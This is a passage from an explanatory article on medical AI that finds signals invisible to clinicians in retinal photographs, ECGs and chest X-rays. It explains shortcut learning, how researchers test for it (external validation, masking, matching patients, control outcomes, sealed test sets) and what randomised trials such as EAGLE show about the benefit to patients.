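All five differences were smaller in the larger set, most of them by more than half. This usually happens when researchers pick the strongest results from a small sample, because luck has inflated some of them. Optic disc size was among the clearest differences in the first 100 photographs (0.71) but failed the retest, and the last two differences in the table only just passed. Without the third set, the team would have reported several differences that probably don't exist. The 500 photographs also came from about 367 patients, some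 of whom contributed both eyes, which makes the results look slightly more certain than they are.

Before training, 26 ophthalmologists looked at 100 pairs of retinal photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and chose the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. They then watched a short presentation on the new features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, which took about 15 minutes. Afterwards, they were right 65.9% of the time. Thirty-one people who had never studied a retina improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

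The ophthalmologists chose between paired photographs, so their score is an AUC of 0.66 and can be compared directly with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. The team concludes that people had picked up what the network had learned, which is roughly fair for this network. But the network was weak compared with Google's, which had an AUC of 0.97. By that standard, the trained ophthalmologists were using about 5% of the signal. If they had judged photographs one at a time, as a clinic would, they would have been right only about 61% of the time.

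It's also uncertain whether the ophthalmologists used the five features. Together, those features would give an AUC of about 0.65 if they were independent. The real figure must be lower, because the number of branches, the number of meeting points and the total length measure nearly the same thing. Yet the ophthalmologists scored 0.66. They may have picked up something else from the practice pairs, such as a general impression of male and female retinas. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A group that had only the practice would have made that possible.

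Still, this is the best demonstration that clinicians can learn to see part of a signal they had missed. Complete beginners matched the specialists, which suggests that the specialists had lacked a rule, not skill or good eyesight, and that years of looking at retinas for other reasons had not taught them one. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, which took professionals years to master until someone described the distinguishing feature to novices.

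### Morphing a low-risk heartbeat into a high-risk one

Sex is useful for experiments because the answer is already known. Obermeyer and colleagues applied a similar idea to the risk of sudden cardiac death, which doctors badly want to know. Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the rhythms that cause it, but doctors choose who gets one mainly by ejection fraction, a poor guide. Most defibrillators implanted on that basis never fire, and many people who die suddenly had a normal ejection fraction or had never had it measured.

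To find out what their network had learned from the Swedish ECGs and death certificates, the team used a counterfactual, which is a real recording altered just enough to change the model's output.

Altering the voltages directly would be simple but misleading, because adding a faint jitter that no heart produces and no person would notice can often raise a network's output. The team therefore trained a second network, a generator, to draw realistic ECGs. The podcast Code & Cure identifies it as a variational autoencoder. This type of network has two halves: one compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers, z, and the other, G, draws a heartbeat from such a list. Once the network has been trained on real ECGs, nearly any small change to the list gives another plausible heartbeat.

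The researchers could then start with the ECG of a real low-risk patient and compress it into its list of numbers. The risk network, f, scores the heartbeat that the generator draws from that list, and calculus gives the small change to the list that would raise the score fastest:

new z = z + η × ∂f(G(z))/∂z

Here η is a small step size. Repeating the step many times gives a sequence in which the same patient's heartbeat gradually changes from low-risk to high-risk. Unlike a saliency map, the sequence shows what changes as well as where.

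Cardiologists already associate many of the changes with risk, including a shift in the heart's electrical axis, the overall direction in which the electrical wave travels (Patient Care Online, 2026). This is reassuring, because a generator that produced only unfamiliar patterns might have been malfunctioning. But one change was new to the team and, as far as they know, to the medical literature. In lead aVL, which records the heart's activity from the direction of the left shoulder, the end of the main spike became slurred, falling gradually instead of sharply. The team suggests that the electrical wave is breaking up as it passes through the muscle.

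A generated picture can't prove this. The generator learned which features tend to occur together in real ECGs, so when it changes one that affects the risk score, it may also change others that don't, and the slurring could have been one of those. One of *Nature*'s referees pointed out that the slurring could also depend on which patient's ECG the researchers started from. The team replied that they had repeated the process several times, and that the changes in aVL were consistently the most visible. This exchange is in the *Peer Review File*, which describes an earlier version of the study, so its figures differ somewhat from the published ones.

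The team also measured the slurring in real patients, using two simple numbers based on how quickly the voltage changes and how quickly that rate changes. Another referee noted that a similar appearance in aVL goes along with a known fault in one branch of the heart's wiring, which tilts the electrical axis. In the earlier version, after the team adjusted for the axis and other standard ECG measurements, one of the two numbers in aVL was still related to sudden death, about as strongly as the axis was. The other was no longer clearly related to sudden death, though both were related to dangerous rhythms. So the slurring seems to contain some new information, but not much.

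### How well the risk score holds up

The slurring matters only if the network that led to it predicts sudden death. In the network's high-risk group (2.2% of patients), the published sudden death rate was 7.0% a year, compared with 4.6% among patients flagged by the standard ultrasound measure. Scientific American reports that more than 86% of the high-risk group had not been flagged by the ultrasound measure.

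That last figure needs careful reading, because an ultrasound can't flag a patient who has never had one. In the earlier version, about 53% of the high-risk ECGs came from patients with no recorded ejection fraction, 28% from patients above the 35% cut-off and 19% from patients at or below it (calculated from the group sizes in the review file). The network therefore flagged patients with no recorded result more often than patients whose result was above the cut-off. Flagging unscanned patients is useful, but it is different from finding risk that a scan missed. In that version, about four-fifths of the sudden deaths occurred among people the network had not flagged.

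The team had split the Swedish data before starting. They used 30% for training and 30% for checking results, and left the remaining 40% unopened. Once *Nature* was willing to go ahead, they planned to retrain the network on the first 60%, freeze it, and then run the main analyses on the untouched 40%. This guards against the common problem of researchers repeatedly adjusting a model until it happens to suit the patients they are testing it on. In the earlier version, the high-risk group was 1.8% of the sample and had a death rate of 6.1%. The published numbers are slightly better, as one might hope from a network with twice as much training data.

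The tests outside Sweden used different kinds of data. The American data recorded dangerous heart rhythms instead of sudden deaths, and the Taiwanese data came from emergency patients, with a chosen number of cases and controls. One referee called these tests "forced" and suggested moving or dropping them. The team kept them, arguing that every definition of sudden cardiac death has its own errors, so a network that predicts outcomes under several definitions is more likely to have found the actual risk. That seems right, although the differences make the individual scores hard to compare.

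The American data also showed that a threshold that suits one population may not suit another. In the earlier version, the cut-off that put 1.8% of Swedish ECGs in the high-risk group put 22.6% of American ones there. Dangerous rhythms were also more common in the American high-risk group, at 10.9% within a year compared with 3.4% in the Swedish one. The American patients were probably sicker, and their hospitals record such rhythms more often. But a hospital that expected to follow up one patient in fifty would have had to follow up more than one in five.

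In the Taiwanese test described earlier, the network predicted arrests caused by a disordered rhythm much better than other arrests. This also makes it unlikely that the network had merely learned to recognise very ill people. It may detect some general ill health as well, since the AUC for the other arrests in the earlier version had an uncertainty range of about 0.54 to 0.66, but most of its signal appears to concern the heart's rhythm.

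The team had magnetic resonance scans of the heart for some of the high-risk patients. These showed subtle, widespread fibrosis, scarring that can disturb the electrical wave and cause dangerous rhythms. This fits the idea that slurring comes from a wave breaking up in damaged muscle. But doctors order such scans for selected patients. Obermeyer also told Scientific American that the link is preliminary and that nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. One referee had asked the team to label the link clearly as speculation.

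Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the study and wrote a commentary on it for *Nature*, told the magazine that the team had "extracted new knowledge" from an AI model. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest centre at Cedars-Sinai and had no part in the work, said that much more research is needed before doctors use it to choose patients for defibrillators. These views are compatible, because a pattern can be a real discovery about hearts long before there is enough evidence to justify operating on the basis of it.

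### What the visible sign leaves out

The network seems to detect more than the slurring in aVL. People could see the change most clearly in that lead, but it was one of the less informative leads when used alone. A referee was surprised that a single lead should matter so much and asked how well the network could do with only aVL, so the team trained twelve new networks, each on one lead. In these tests on the earlier version, the network with all twelve leads had an AUC of 0.84, the one restricted to aVL had 0.79, and the other single-lead networks had between 0.78 and 0.82.

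The two measures of the slurring gave a similar result, with AUCs of 0.58 each in aVL and slightly higher values of 0.61 and 0.63 in lead III. The team acknowledged that this challenged what they had believed. They now think the network detects some process spread throughout the heart muscle.

That may be true, and widespread fibrosis would fit it well, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The machine calculates the six limb leads from two independent recordings. Lead aVL, for example, is lead I minus half of lead II. A disturbance that shows up in one of these leads will usually show up in others, wherever in the heart it comes from. The six chest leads are recorded separately and did about as well, which is better evidence, although they too record the same heart from nearby.

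A simple measurement of the slurring has an AUC of around 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the network. That is about 6% of the signal by the formula used for the weak hearts. A sharper definition might recover more, and accounts of the study still describe the sign slightly differently. One referee called it a missing S wave (the small dip after the main spike), while Patient Care Online describes a slurring at the end of the R wave (the spike itself). Even with a sharper definition, the network would mostly be using other signs that cardiologists already know and changes that nobody has described.

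The faint and scattered part of the signal also seems to matter most for finding the few patients at greatest risk, which is what doctors would use it for. The single-lead networks had AUCs close to the full network's but were worse at this task. The sudden death rate was between about 2% and 5% a year in the high-risk groups they picked, compared with 6.1% in a group of the same size picked using all twelve leads. A human reader who learned to recognise one sign in one lead would presumably do no better than a single-lead network.

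This limits how well a doctor can use a visible sign to check a warning. The network may be right to flag a patient whose aVL looks crisp, because the score depends on much more than that lead, and a slurred aVL is by itself only weak evidence of risk. The team told the referees that they had singled out the slurring more to generate hypotheses about the heart than for its predictive power, and suggested comparing ECGs with biopsies. If fibrosis turns out to be the cause, doctors could check some of the network's warnings by looking for it with a scan, even when they see nothing unusual in the ECG.

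## How can a true signal be told from an accident of the data?

Nobody has yet confirmed what the sudden-death network responds to in the heart, so the main reason to trust it is that its predictions have been accurate so far. But a network can also predict accurately by using a shortcut, which is a cue, such as the make of scanner, that predicts the label in the data at hand without reflecting the patient's condition.

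Some shortcuts are easy to see. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest to drain the air, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when the X-ray showed a tube and 0.770 when it didn't. The patients without tubes include those not yet treated, who need the diagnosis most. A radiologist has a fair chance of catching this, because both the lung and the tube are visible and an obvious collapse marked "healthy" looks wrong.

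When people cannot perceive a signal, they cannot tell by looking whether an individual answer is wrong. A high score on a set of test patients may be the only evidence that the network works, but a network can also score highly by relying on a shortcut.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that networks can find associations even in datasets made of random numbers. Those chance associations don't hold in new patients, so the routine test on patients left out of training exposes them. A shortcut, by contrast, passes that test as long as the test patients come from the same places as the training patients.

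### A model that only recognises the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 X-rays. At hospital A, 60% of the patients have the disease, and at hospital B, 10% do. A model learns only to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, and it flags every patient from A.

| | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (all flagged) | 600 | 400 |
| Hospital B (none flagged) | 100 | 900 |

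It catches 600 of the 700 cases, a sensitivity of 86%, and leaves 900 of the 1,300 others unflagged, a specificity of 69%. The formula used earlier for a yes-or-no cue gives the AUC:

AUC = ½ + (600/700 − 400/1,300)/2 ≈ 0.77

An AUC of 0.77 is higher than several of the published results for retinal photographs. But the model would be useless at a third hospital, since it could only flag patients by whether their X-rays resembled those from hospital A or B. Testing it on another 10,000 patients from A and B would give 0.77 again. Calculating the AUC separately within each hospital would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.5 in both.

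*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Indiana University's hospital network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward, and the labelling software there also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia labels with an AUC of 0.861.

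A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. In Indiana it scored 0.815. The network could therefore detect pneumonia, and did so about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on, but pooling the two hospitals had made it look much better than it was.

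Networks can very easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left or right, which differs between hospitals. Removing the markers would not have been enough to hide the source, though. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions could each identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

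### Testing at other hospitals

External validation can often tell a true signal from an accident of the data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 detector that many teams had announced early in the pandemic (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). The 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while all 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

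The network did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained a network on the Spanish X-rays, which seemed a fairer collection because the sick and healthy patients came from the same region. That network also did well on new Spanish images and badly on images from the original sources.

A drop like this doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, because patients elsewhere may have milder disease, or hospitals may define the disease differently. DeGrave and colleagues checked the second possibility by counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also occurred with simpler networks.

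External validation can also miss a shortcut, because some shortcuts exist everywhere. Suppose that at every hospital in a country, 80% of patients with some disease have their X-ray taken in bed, compared with 30% of patients without it. A network that recognised only the bedside view would have an AUC of 0.75 at each hospital, so validating it at more of them would not reveal that it was detecting doctors' existing worry about the patient rather than the disease.

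DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam were accurate in both collections. Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative X-rays in the same way in both. The half of the performance that remained when the networks were tested on the Spanish X-rays may therefore also come partly from shortcuts. Because the other half was lost, the team concludes that only a minority of the networks' total performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That conclusion seems right in direction, although the study did not measure how much each shared cue contributed.

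A shared shortcut is dangerous in practice because it disappears in the cases where the network would be most useful. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to recognise chest tubes. In an emergency department, it might miss an untreated collapsed lung because the patient would not yet have a tube.

Testing at many outside hospitals therefore matters less than testing at least at one where the shortcut is not linked to the disease. The Brazilian study of the Yale ECG network broke that link unusually well. Its participants had echocardiograms whether or not a doctor suspected anything, so cues about which patients worried their doctors could hardly explain the network's success.

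*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, warns that a shortcut in a pre-trained network, such as a foundation model, can pass into the many tools built on it. If two companies start from the same foundation model, agreement between their products would be weaker evidence of a true signal than it appears.

### Covering or altering the recording

Researchers can also change part of a recording and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that saliency maps often highlighted the left and right markers, so they swapped the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a millionfold (13.85 on the log-odds scale). When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four raised the odds by more. This is convincing evidence that the marker mattered for that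 pair of images. But the researchers had to suspect the marker before they could test it, and they could recognize it on the maps only because it was visible.

A broader approach is to cover the place where the disease should be. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Spanish chest X-rays after blacking out a rectangle covering the lungs. The networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74 and fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85. A statistical model given only birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.60 and 0.72, so those facts did not fully explain the networks' results. A radiology resident shown images with the lungs covered found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

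The resident's result would nearly settle the matter for an ordinary finding, but it can't for an imperceptible signal, because a clinician can see neither shortcuts nor real imperceptible signals. A very ill patient might look different in the neck, shoulders or abdomen in ways no one has described. The results on American X-rays are better evidence. Networks trained on images without lungs were close to useless on them (0.52 to 0.58), which suggests that they had mostly learned peculiarities of the Spanish collection. Networks trained on whole images also did much worse on the American X-rays, scoring between 0.56 and 0.72.

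The same team found that a reassuring result from covering part of an image can be misleading. In retinal photographs, networks should detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from the optic disc. When the researchers covered the disc with a rectangle, the AUC fell to 0.44, about chance, as it should. They then took a network trained on images showing only the disc and enlarged the visible area only in the glaucoma photographs. The AUC rose to 1.0. Eye doctors judge glaucoma partly by how much of the disc its central hollow takes up. The network may instead have been relying on the size of the disc, which alone is not a sign of the disease.

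Covering part of the data as a test also depends on knowing where signs of the disease cannot appear. But no one knows which part of a retinal photograph should carry no information about sex, or which part of a heartbeat should carry none about sudden death.

Counterfactual images test a network by changing one thing in an image instead of covering part of it. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. When the tool added one disease at a time to X-rays with no abnormal findings, every published network tested also raised its scores for diseases that had not been added. For instance, adding a lung mass moved patients up by 20 to 58 percentile points in one foundation model's rankings for the conditions tested. The networks seem to have learned partly that sick people tend to have more than one disease.

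Some of that rise may have been correct, because the editing tool made unrequested changes. For most of the diseases, it enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images when asked for something else. Two radiologists discovered this by looking at 800 edited images, 93% of which they judged realistic. They could see an enlarged heart, but if an editing tool also altered an imperceptible signal, they would approve the image and the test result would be wrong.

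Training a new network on both the edited and real images made it much less likely to confuse one disease with another. But it then tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, presumably because the tool had added only one disease at a time.

### Matching patients on suspected shortcuts

If researchers suspect that a network is using the hospital as a shortcut, they can choose patients so that the disease is equally common at each hospital. Recognising the hospital then gives the network no advantage. Zech and colleagues tested this by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

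| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five networks, the one trained on matched hospitals scored worst on the internal test and best in Indiana. A developer who chose by the internal test, as is usual, would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the individual figures are rough, but all four unmatched networks performed worse there than on the internal test.

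Matching works only for differences that someone has thought of and recorded. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department ones without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could have used the department as a shortcut even within one hospital. The shortcut was probably weak, because nearly all the bedside X-rays came from the wards. Based on the patient numbers, recognising the department would by itself give an AUC of only about 0.51.

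Matching patients on every factor at once soon becomes impossible. Three hospitals, four makes of machine, two views, five age bands and two sexes make 240 combinations, and most would contain few patients with an uncommon disease. Matching can also remove a real signal. If a disease makes the heart look older, matching patients on how old their hearts look would hide part of what the network correctly detects.

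Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, combine matching with saliency maps to look for shortcuts that people can't see. Suppose a network may be detecting fluid around the lungs partly by recognising the patient's sex. The researchers train a second network to detect fluid on data balanced by sex, and a third to predict sex. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each network. If the first network's ranking is more similar to the sex network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the first network has probably used sex as a shortcut.

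According to the team, the measure rises and falls with how strongly sex and disease are correlated in the training data, as it should. No one has to see or locate the cue, but someone still has to suspect that the network relies on sex and have each patient's sex on record. Two networks can also rely on the same region for different reasons.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examines the data before anyone builds a diagnostic network. Its "detectives" are networks that respond to only one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 X-rays from the others, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. The study found such shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. That is reassuring about sharpness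 and contrast, but those three collections could still contain shortcuts that no detective was trained to find.

Even a visible shortcut can be recorded incorrectly. Pedersen and colleagues compared a model's performance on X-rays with and without chest tubes. For patients without a collapsed lung, a program had generated the tube labels. When the team looked at five of the images, three marked as having no tube did have one. Five images is a tiny sample, but matching patients on these labels could have left much of the shortcut in place.

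### Outcomes a model should not be able to predict

Researchers can look for shortcuts they haven't thought of by training a network to predict something the recording can't contain. If it succeeds, it must be using other information that correlates with the answer. Hill, Koback and Schilling tried this at Dartmouth Health in 2024 with over 25,000 knee X-rays from an osteoarthritis study. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

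The beer result is slightly better than Google's AUCs for smoking (0.71) and cardiac events (0.70) from retinal photographs, so an AUC of around 0.7 is very weak evidence that the body contains the signal. The retinal results may still reflect a real signal, since smoking can damage blood vessels, while beer leaves no known mark on a knee.

The networks that predicted what people eat and drink from knee X-rays had relied on race, gender, the city and the model of X-ray machine, according to Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research*. These are related to diet, so the correlation was real even though the knee had nothing to do with it. The same networks could also predict the year of an X-ray. When the researchers removed the influence of one cue, such as the manufacturer, the networks used others. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays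 of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill said that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns.

Hill's team cautions that a network's ability to learn a cue for one task doesn't mean that it uses the cue for another. A network trained to detect knee arthritis might ignore cues about the city, because arthritis leaves much stronger evidence in the bones.

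A control outcome is most informative when a network could predict it using the same shortcuts suspected for the real outcome. Beer drinking would be a poor control for a network whose likely shortcut is the intensive care unit's scanner. The sudden-death study used a closer control, cardiac arrests not caused by a disordered rhythm, in patients who had also been seriously ill.

Shuffling the labels, as the health insurance study did, is a weaker check. It breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including any shortcuts, so if the model's score then falls to 0.5, that rules out only chance and some programming errors.

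It's also hard to know which outcomes are impossible to predict from an image. In 2016, an ophthalmologist could reasonably have named the patient's sex as something a retinal photograph could not reveal, but models have since predicted it from such photographs. When a model unexpectedly succeeds on a control outcome, that result alone can't show whether it used a shortcut or found a real signal.

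### Data kept sealed until the model is frozen

Researchers usually try many versions of a network. If they compare the versions on the same test patients, some will score well by chance. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and each measured AUC has a random error of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will appear nearly 0.04 better than it really is. In practice the bias would be smaller, because the versions share test patients and their errors are therefore correlated. Testing on data kept sealed until the network is final removes this bias, and it also stops a team from quietly changing its research question after seeing the results.

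Sealing a test set does not protect against shortcuts that the sealed data share with the rest of the data. Zech and colleagues tested their networks only on patients who were not in the training data, and the pooled AUC of 0.931 was still misleading. A perfectly sealed set from the same two hospitals would have given much the same figure.

This applies to the sudden-death network too. The Swedish patients whose data its developers kept sealed came from the same region as the rest, and shared the same hospitals and way of filling in death certificates. The American and Taiwanese results are more useful for judging whether the network had learned something peculiar to that region.

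## Do patients benefit when clinicians act on findings they cannot see?

A network can detect a true signal accurately without helping patients. A flag helps only if a clinician orders the confirmatory test, the test finds disease, and treatment improves the patient's outcome. Suppose a network flags 100 people, of whom 30 have a weak heart. If doctors scan half of the 100, they will find about 15 with a weak heart, and if treatment keeps one in 15 out of hospital, one person in the original 100 benefits. This overstates the flag's benefit, because doctors would have scanned some of these people anyway.

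Studies of accuracy can't measure how much patients benefit, because that requires a comparison group whose clinicians don't see the network's results. The fairest way to form one is a randomised trial, in which clinicians are randomly assigned to see the results or not.

### The EAGLE trial

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports EAGLE, a trial of the Mayo Clinic's network in ordinary primary care. The trial randomly divided 120 care teams into two groups. The 181 clinicians in one group could see the network's results, and the 177 in the other could not. Over eight months, 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure had an ECG as part of their routine care, and the network flagged 6% of them.

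The table shows what happened within 90 days. The row for an ejection fraction of 40% or below comes from a later analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*.

| | Clinicians saw the results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| New diagnosis, ejection fraction 50% or below | 2.1% | 1.6% |
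| New diagnosis, ejection fraction 40% or below | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| Flagged patients with a new diagnosis (50% or below) | 19.5% | 14.5% |

The trial met its goal, with five extra diagnoses for every 1,000 people who had an ECG. The tool flagged about 60 of every 1,000, and their diagnosis rate rose by five percentage points, which accounts for only about three of the five. The other two were among people with a negative result, for whom the tool recommended no further testing. These extra diagnoses probably reflect chance differences between the trial's two groups, or clinicians who had become more alert to weak hearts.

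About half of the flagged patients whose clinicians saw the result never had the suggested echocardiogram. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, the clinicians received an email suggesting the scan, then follow-up emails if they neither ordered it nor gave a reason for refusing.

Of the flagged patients whom clinicians scanned, 22.1% had an ejection fraction of 40% or below, compared with 22.7% under usual care. The extra scans therefore found disease nearly as often as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway, which suggests that doctors' judgement did little to separate the flagged patients with weak hearts from the false alarms. If so, many of the roughly 350 flagged patients who were not scanned also had weak hearts, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

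EAGLE measured diagnoses but not whether patients benefited from them. The cost-effectiveness analysis took the benefits of treatment from earlier drug trials, so it assumes that people diagnosed early by a network benefit as much as the patients in those trials did. According to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, the clinic paid for EAGLE and has licensed the network to two companies.

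### Who followed the alerts

*Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) compared the clinicians in EAGLE who usually acted on the alerts with those who usually didn't. According to Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*, the analysis covered 165 clinicians, and the high adopters were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction. Rushlow said the size of the difference surprised the team, but it seems less surprising given that clinicians who order more echocardiograms will find more weak hearts, with or without AI. The trial also didn't randomly assign clinicians to follow the alerts, so the two groups may have had different patients.

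The high adopters tended to have less experience with medically complex patients, while age, sex, years in practice and number of patients made no significant difference. Fierce Biotech's *Mayo Clinic AI study finds early adopters catch more heart disease* adds that they were more often nurse practitioners and physician assistants than physicians.

This has at least two possible explanations. Clinicians used to complex patients may have had good reasons for ignoring an alert, such as a patient being too frail to benefit from treatment. Or they may have trusted their own reading of an ECG that looked normal to them. The similar yield of the extra scans fits the second explanation slightly better, but it doesn't measure frailty. Rushlow concludes that AI tools must fit smoothly into clinicians' work, which is plausible, but a comparison of clinicians' backgrounds is weak evidence for it.

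### Alerts about the risk of death

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial in Taiwan, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The trial used a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of dying by analyzing their ECG. It randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients, under the care of 39 physicians, to an alert group or a control group. When the network predicted a high risk for a patient in the alert group, the physician received a report and a warning message. The alert named no disease, so the physicians had no single test to confirm it.

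Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83, with an uncertainty range of 0.70 to 0.99. The range only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect.

The result is more convincing because the benefit was concentrated among high-risk patients. An alert should help only patients who trigger one, and about 10% of these hospital patients scored above the threshold. The cardiologist Eric Topol put the benefit among high-risk patients at seven fewer deaths per 100. That works out to 0.7 fewer deaths per 100 across all patients, which accounts for the whole difference between the groups.

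It is unclear how the alerts prevented deaths. Flagged patients received more intensive care, and their cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the counts are small, roughly 19 deaths against 2. Cardiac deaths also account for only about two of the seven deaths prevented per 100 flagged patients. The rest had other causes, and in the control group a high score was also associated with deaths from cancer and sepsis. The network may have been detecting general ill health, and the alert may simply have led physicians to re-examine very sick patients.

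An alert based on something physicians can already see might have worked as well. The network's score was related to age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score that nurses calculate from vital signs. The control group received no alert, so the trial can't show how much of any benefit came from the hidden signal and how much from the warning itself. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study that found minimal impact from alerts based on an early-warning score, which somewhat supports the network's value. The same physicians also treated both groups, and if intensive care beds were scarce, moving flagged patients into them could have kept control patients out.

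Thirteen of the researchers may profit from the network's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. None of this makes the result wrong, but the trial needs to be repeated elsewhere. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other randomised trial that reported fewer deaths as its primary outcome.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported a second Taiwanese trial, which used AI on hospital wards to alert doctors to weak hearts. According to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, the alerts improved diagnosis without increasing the number of echocardiograms. Doctors consulted cardiologists more often, and the echocardiograms they ordered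 found disease more often. Neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital, according to the review.

### Screening in pregnancy

Peripartum cardiomyopathy is a weakening of the heart late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world. Doctors there often diagnose it late, and about half of the women die after diagnosis, according to *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments*. Earlier diagnosis could therefore matter a great deal.

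*Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) compared AI screening with usual care in 1,195 women (Physician's Weekly, 2024). Screening with a digital stethoscope that records an ECG doubled the number of weak hearts found, with one extra case for every 47 women screened. Usual care found a weak heart in 2.0% of women, so the rate with screening must have been about 4.1%.

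The team also tried a network that reads an ordinary twelve-lead ECG. It found weak hearts in 3.4% of women, not significantly more than usual care (P = 0.125), as MDedge reports. With about 600 women in each group, the stethoscope, which did succeed, found roughly four more cases than the ECG network. So the trial is stronger evidence that this kind of screening finds cases than that the stethoscope is the better tool.

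Adedinsewo told Medical Xpress (2024) that her team still had to test whether Nigerian doctors and nurses would adopt the tool and whether it improves care. The benefit will also depend on the country. In the United States, the condition affects about 1 in 2,000 women, so clinicians would have to screen about that many to find one case, even with a perfect tool. A later study, *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients*, tested two commercial networks on 1,820 women in four countries. The refined version distinguished sick from healthy women well everywhere, but its sensitivity varied between sites.

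### An AI stethoscope in British surgeries

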